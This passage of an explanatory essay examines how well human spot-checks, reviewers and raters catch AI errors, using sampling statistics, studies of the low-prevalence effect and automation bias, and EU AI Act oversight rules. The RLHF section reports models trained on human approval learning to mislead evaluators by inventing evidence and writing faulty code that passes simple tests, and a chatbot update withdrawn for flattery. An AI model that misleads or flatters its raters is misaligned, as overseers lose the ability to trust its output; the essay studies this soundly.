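The explanations in the bottom row of the table told people why the system was unsure, for instance because two documents disagreed. They may have slightly reduced how often people used wrong verdicts, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and some readers found the explanations confusing.

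Other warnings have had clearer effects. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered users' trust in an AI and made them more accurate. Warren and colleagues cite another, by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. A warning lowers confidence in everything it covers, so it improves judgement only if it appears more often on wrong claims than on right ones.

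One person Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to bold its least certain statements and ask users to fact-check them. Users could then focus their limited effort on those claims and judge for themselves whether they were true. This would fail in the syrup example, though, if the model assigned as much confidence to "aged two and over" as to the dose.

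## What human spot-checks can and cannot do as oversight

Passages, explanations and confidence labels all leave the final judgement to a person. Companies and lawmakers both count on that person to catch AI errors, but they define the job differently.

A user checks an answer to protect one decision. Suppose, as before, that the dose in the syrup example has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and that the parent recognises 60 per cent of such errors. If the parent checks the dose and notices nothing wrong, the chance of an error falls to about 2 per cent. That is useful protection for one child, and the parent doesn't need to know anything about the chatbot's other answers.

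A reviewer samples a system's output to judge whether the system is good enough to use. A hospital might ask doctors to read some of the notes an AI tool has drafted, then rely on their conclusion for thousands of notes that nobody read.

Raters are people, usually paid, who judge answers so that a developer can evaluate or train a model. If they approve wrong answers, the model may learn to produce more of them.

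### The chance of catching an error

For a reviewer, the basic question is how likely a sample is to reveal that a system makes mistakes. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the reviewer's hit rate and *n* the number of answers checked. A single check catches an error only if the answer is wrong and the reviewer recognises it, which has a probability of *p* × *h*. The check catches nothing with a probability of 1 − *ph*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them catch nothing with a probability of (1 − *ph*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

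$$P(\text{at least one error caught}) = 1 - (1 - ph)^n$$

With 5 per cent of answers wrong and 20 checks, a reviewer who recognises every error has a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

For a reviewer who recognises half of them, the chance is 40 per cent:

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40$$

The same formula gives the number of checks that a reviewer needs for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error:

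| Share of answers that are wrong | Hit rate 100% | Hit rate 50% | Hit rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 9,985 |

The last column is not especially pessimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

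Catching an error in a sample does not remove the others. If 5 per cent of 10,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer who checks 119 answers and recognises half of the errors among them will catch about three of the 500. The other 497 or so remain unless the finding leads someone to repair the system or stop using it.

### What finding no errors proves

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has learned something, but often very little. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a standard statistical result for this case. If *k* checks all come back clean, the most that a reviewer can claim with 95 per cent confidence is that the error rate is no higher than

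$$1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

If the true rate were higher than this limit, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer misses some, the formula gives a limit on *p* × *h* rather than *p*, and the limit on *p* is that result divided by the hit rate, *h*.

| Checks that found nothing wrong | Highest plausible error rate, hit rate 100% | Highest plausible error rate, hit rate 50% |
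|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

If a reviewer misses half the errors, 20 clean checks are compatible with a system that gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong. They are also weak evidence for distinguishing between lower error rates. For example, the likelihood ratio in favour of a 1 per cent error rate over a 5 per cent one is only 1.5.

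Lijo works out when not checking at all would be justified. In the example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error in an AI draft, and a missed error takes ten hours to fix. Checking is no longer worth the time once fewer than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. To establish that the rate is this low, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors. If the checker catches only half of the errors, the number rises to about 700. A new version of the model could have a different error rate, so the count should then start again.

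### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula applies only if the sample resembles the rest of the output. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The tool helped create 7,545 notes, and the physicians evaluated 356 of them (4.7 per cent). A sample of that size is large enough to reveal common errors. But if physicians mostly fill in evaluation forms on quiet days or after simple consultations, the worst notes may be among those they didn't evaluate.

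Suppose that 80 per cent of a system's answers are to easy questions and 1 per cent of these are wrong, while the other 20 per cent are to hard questions and 21 per cent of these are wrong. The overall error rate is 5 per cent. A reviewer who recognises every error has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one in 20 easy answers, a 64 per cent chance in 20 random answers (from the formula), and a 99 per cent chance in 20 hard answers. A reviewer who wants to find errors should therefore check the answers most likely to be wrong, but should not report the error rate among them as the system's overall rate. Ordinary users can't be relied on to check this way, since their checking in the browser experiment did not detectably track which answers were wrong.

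The checks must also be independent. A checker learns less about a system from 20 claims in one long answer than from one claim in each of 20 answers, because errors cluster in some answers.

Mistaken confirmations do damage that is harder to see. The checker in the earlier example who accepted any topical match caught only 15 per cent of false claims. If 5 per cent of claims are wrong, 20 such checks have a 14 per cent chance of catching at least one error. In the other 86 per cent of cases, the record will show 20 confirmed claims, and a manager can't tell from it whether the checks were careful.

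An average hit rate can also hide a kind of error that a reviewer never recognises. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something rather than inserting a mistake. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness. But if a reviewer's hit rate for some kind of error is zero, the formula gives zero however many answers they check.

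### Why rare errors are harder to notice

Research on visual search suggests that the hit rate, which we have held constant so far, falls as errors become rarer. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and the researchers vary how often a target is present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first of them, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

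Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff, and drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards become rare.

People who rarely see a target may come to need more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Another explanation is that their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

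If the effect were as large for AI errors as in the 2005 experiment, it would increase the number of checks needed, though less than the rarity of errors does. When half the answers are wrong, a reviewer with a 93 per cent hit rate needs five checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching an error. When 1 per cent are wrong, the same reviewer needs 321 checks, and a reviewer with a 70 per cent hit rate needs 427. A more accurate system still lets fewer errors through overall. In the 2005 experiment, people missed a target in 3.5 per cent of all images when targets were common and in 0.3 per cent when they were rare.

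A second reviewer is an obvious remedy, but it can fail. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. Voting improves accuracy only if each voter is right more than half the time. Three independent voters who each recognise 45 per cent of the cancerous cells will, by majority, recognise only

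$$0.45^3 + 3 \times 0.45^2 \times 0.55 \approx 0.43$$

An organisation that wants to catch rare errors should look into any answer that even one reviewer doubts, and accept the extra false alarms.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms.

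Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20 per cent showed cancerous cells. The platform also mixes in images with known answers so it can give feedback. When half of these feedback images were cancerous, instead of 20 per cent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped.

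American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a suggestion that companies periodically insert errors into AI output and record whether reviewers detect them. Reviewers would then encounter errors more often, and companies could measure what share of the planted errors they catch. Without that figure, it is hard to interpret a sample in which reviewers find no errors. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to remove them afterward.

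Experiments with AI output suggest that people become less alert when nothing seems wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code sometimes was correct, sometimes visibly failed a set of checks, and sometimes passed the checks but contained a defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks while feeling highly confident. In interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment, one recalled that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. The interviews left it unclear whether such renewed care lasts beyond the immediate failure.

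In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the error rate. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, and either one, three or five of the attempts were wrong. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People sensibly relied more on a tool that made fewer errors, but their bids changed much less than the error rate did. Neither experiment tested whether people catch a smaller share of an AI's errors when errors are rarer, so the size of this low-prevalence effect for chatbot answers remains uncertain.

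Approval can also become routine when problems are rare. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) examined paid online studies, in which researchers decide whether to accept each participant's work. Few participants had used AI to produce their answers. The researchers running these studies approved more than 99 per cent of those participants' submissions, including cases where the instructions clearly prohibited AI use.

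### When human approval trains the model

Raters' mistakes matter more than a reviewer's because they affect how the model is trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they favour. A program called a reward model usually learns to imitate these judgements and then scores the many answers that training requires. If people approve some wrong answers because they sound convincing, the model can get a higher score by sounding convincing.

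In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained small models, now long outdated, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Then 35 people judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

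After the training, people approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the models' work, depending on the version of the experiment, but the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one version of the story task, and by 18.3 percentage points for programs. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

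The hit rate in the formula fell from 59 per cent to 35 per cent on the story task. If 5 per cent of answers were wrong, a reviewer would then need 171 checks instead of 101 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching an error.

These figures probably exaggerate what ordinary training does. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories off after a few hundred words. As a result, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information the model needed to answer. The reward model received no story at all. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

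Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two versions of the story task with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. They did not rerun the other versions or repeat the human judgements, so it is unclear how much of the fall in the hit rate would remain after the corrections.

Training a model on approval can give it an incentive to mislead, and this has happened in products whose developers trained on users' reactions. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language, such as unverified claims and true statements that gave a false impression.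 Raters who check an answer against evidence give the developer better information than raters who say whether they liked it.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Developers also use AI raters, which can judge far more answers than people can. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the best way to combine human and AI judgements. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and had careful raters establish which were accurate. Then 475 people recruited online judged the sentences, searching the web if they wished. An AI rater also searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers measured its confidence by the share of those judgements that agreed.

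Overall, the AI rater was more accurate than the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of the human raters. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human majority's judgement for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
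|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The result in the last row depended on what the AI showed people. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the verdict was right, but clearly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. This matches what Irons and colleagues and Si and colleagues found about passages and explanations.

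The arrangement has a weakness that the overall figures hide. The AI rater misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of those mistakes were on sentences where it was confident. No person looked at these sentences under the combined system, so the mistakes remained, and they account for roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the best version. Sending people the uncertain cases uses their time well, but an organisation also needs a random sample of the confident ones to find out how often the AI is confidently wrong. (Jain and colleagues also chose the 62 per cent cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, which probably flatters the result a little.)

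The benefit of the AI's help did not last. As the raters gained practice, their individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. After that, search results and quotations made no detectable difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a larger follow-up, which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions covered facts, reasoning, bias, and unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and the researchers deliberately chose sets that were hard for AI. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On 12.7 per cent of all questions, people were right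 and Sonnet was wrong, so a system that always chose the correct answer when either was right would have reached 78.0 per cent.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of confidence measures, models and types of human judgement. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on either the human or the model alone, whichever was better. When Sonnet offered people three possible answers with reasons, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the questions Sonnet had got wrong. It rose on the questions Sonnet had got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

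Shi and colleagues found that human errors correlated less with AI errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with Gemini's (0.60). A person who judges an answer before seeing the AI's opinion is therefore a more independent check than a second model, even if the person is less accurate, which is a good reason to keep people involved. It is unclear how long this check will remain useful. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* reanalysed earlier successes in this field and concluded that they probably depended on people knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

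### Many users who each check a little

A user who checks a few answers learns almost nothing about how often a chatbot is wrong, but we could learn a great deal if someone collected the results from a million such users.

Suppose that a chatbot gives a million answers a week and that one in 1,000 contains the same mistake about medicine labels. Users check 10 per cent of their answers, recognise half of the wrong ones they check, and report 2 per cent of the errors they recognise. The expected number of reports each week is

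1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 1

A single reviewer with the same hit rate would need about 6,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching this mistake. The users catch it 50 times a week without coordinating, but only one of those catches reaches the company. Making errors easier to report could therefore help as much as persuading people to check more.

Reports from users have limits too. A mistake that occurs once in a million answers would produce about one report in 1,000 weeks, so a company can't depend on users to reveal rare dangers. Users also report some correct answers as wrong. If they wrongly reject 1 per cent of the correct answers they check and report 2 per cent of those, the company will receive about 20 mistaken reports for each accurate one, and someone has to investigate them. Repeated complaints about the same point help to identify real faults, since mistaken complaints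 are more scattered unless many people share a misconception.

Pooling reviewers' findings can catch more errors, but not those that every reviewer misses. Litvak's experiment illustrates both effects, though all its reviewers were AI systems. The best one caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers combine their findings.

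Counting can sometimes reveal errors that individual checks have missed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) looked for invented references in four large collections of scientific papers. Even before language models, some references couldn't be matched to a real publication because of typing errors or gaps in databases. The researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and treated the increase since then as a sign of references that AI had made up. The increase shows that many invented references got past the authors, reviewers and editors who could have looked them up, though it doesn't prove that any particular reference is false.

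Most users seem willing to object when a chatbot is wrong. In Pyae's survey, 73.9 per cent agreed that they feel comfortable doing so. But a correction typed into a conversation may help only that user. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes a more formal system for hospitals: a set route for doctors and patients to report suspected errors, a record of each error with the product version, regular audits against the original records, and agreed conditions for suspending the tool. The evidence reviewed in the paper did not include any evaluation of whether these measures reduce harm. They would at least connect the person who notices an error to someone who can act on it, which a thumbs-down button doesn't necessarily do.

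### What the law and chatbot warnings ask of people

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software for assessing job applicants. This requirement, set out in Article 14, applies to the organisations that build and use these systems. It doesn't oblige private users, such as a parent asking a chatbot about cough syrup, to check the answers they get.

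Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly. They must also "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, known as automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for employers, such as how they train overseers, whether the screen design discourages over-reliance, and whether overseers can correct a ranking of applicants.

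Automation bias is a reasonable concern for the law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a wrong mark, and told some that a person had marked it and others that an AI had. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the experts were more likely to let an unfairly harsh mark stand if they thought it came from an AI.

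However, people who are aware of a bias may still miss many errors. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the rule depends on the assumption that people can oversee these systems effectively, though they often do it badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found mixed evidence on whether oversight works, despite its popularity with lawmakers. Even a conscientious overseer can miss errors when there is too much to check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores job interviews, where poor assessments may go unnoticed because the overseer has little time for each of the many applicants.

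Overseers checking a small sample can also see a problem that isn't there, or miss one that is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers a recruitment system whose provider promises that the selection rate for each minority group will be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. From ten women and ten men, the system selects three women and four men. The rate for women is 75 per cent of the rate for men, which breaks the promise, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A sample of 20 is too small to show whether the system is unfair, just as 20 error-free answers are too few to show that a chatbot is reliable.

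Chatbot companies ask users more generally to check answers. OpenAI, for example, tells users to open ChatGPT's citations. Warnings about AI errors can help somewhat. In the experiments for *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who classified simulated medical images were less likely to adopt an AI's mistakes after reading a warning about such mistakes, but they still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

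A standing warning also gives users a reason to check, but it doesn't specify which claim to check, what would count as support, or how often the chatbot is wrong about that kind of question. The parent who reads it and confirms only the name of the syrup has followed the warning without catching the wrong age limit.
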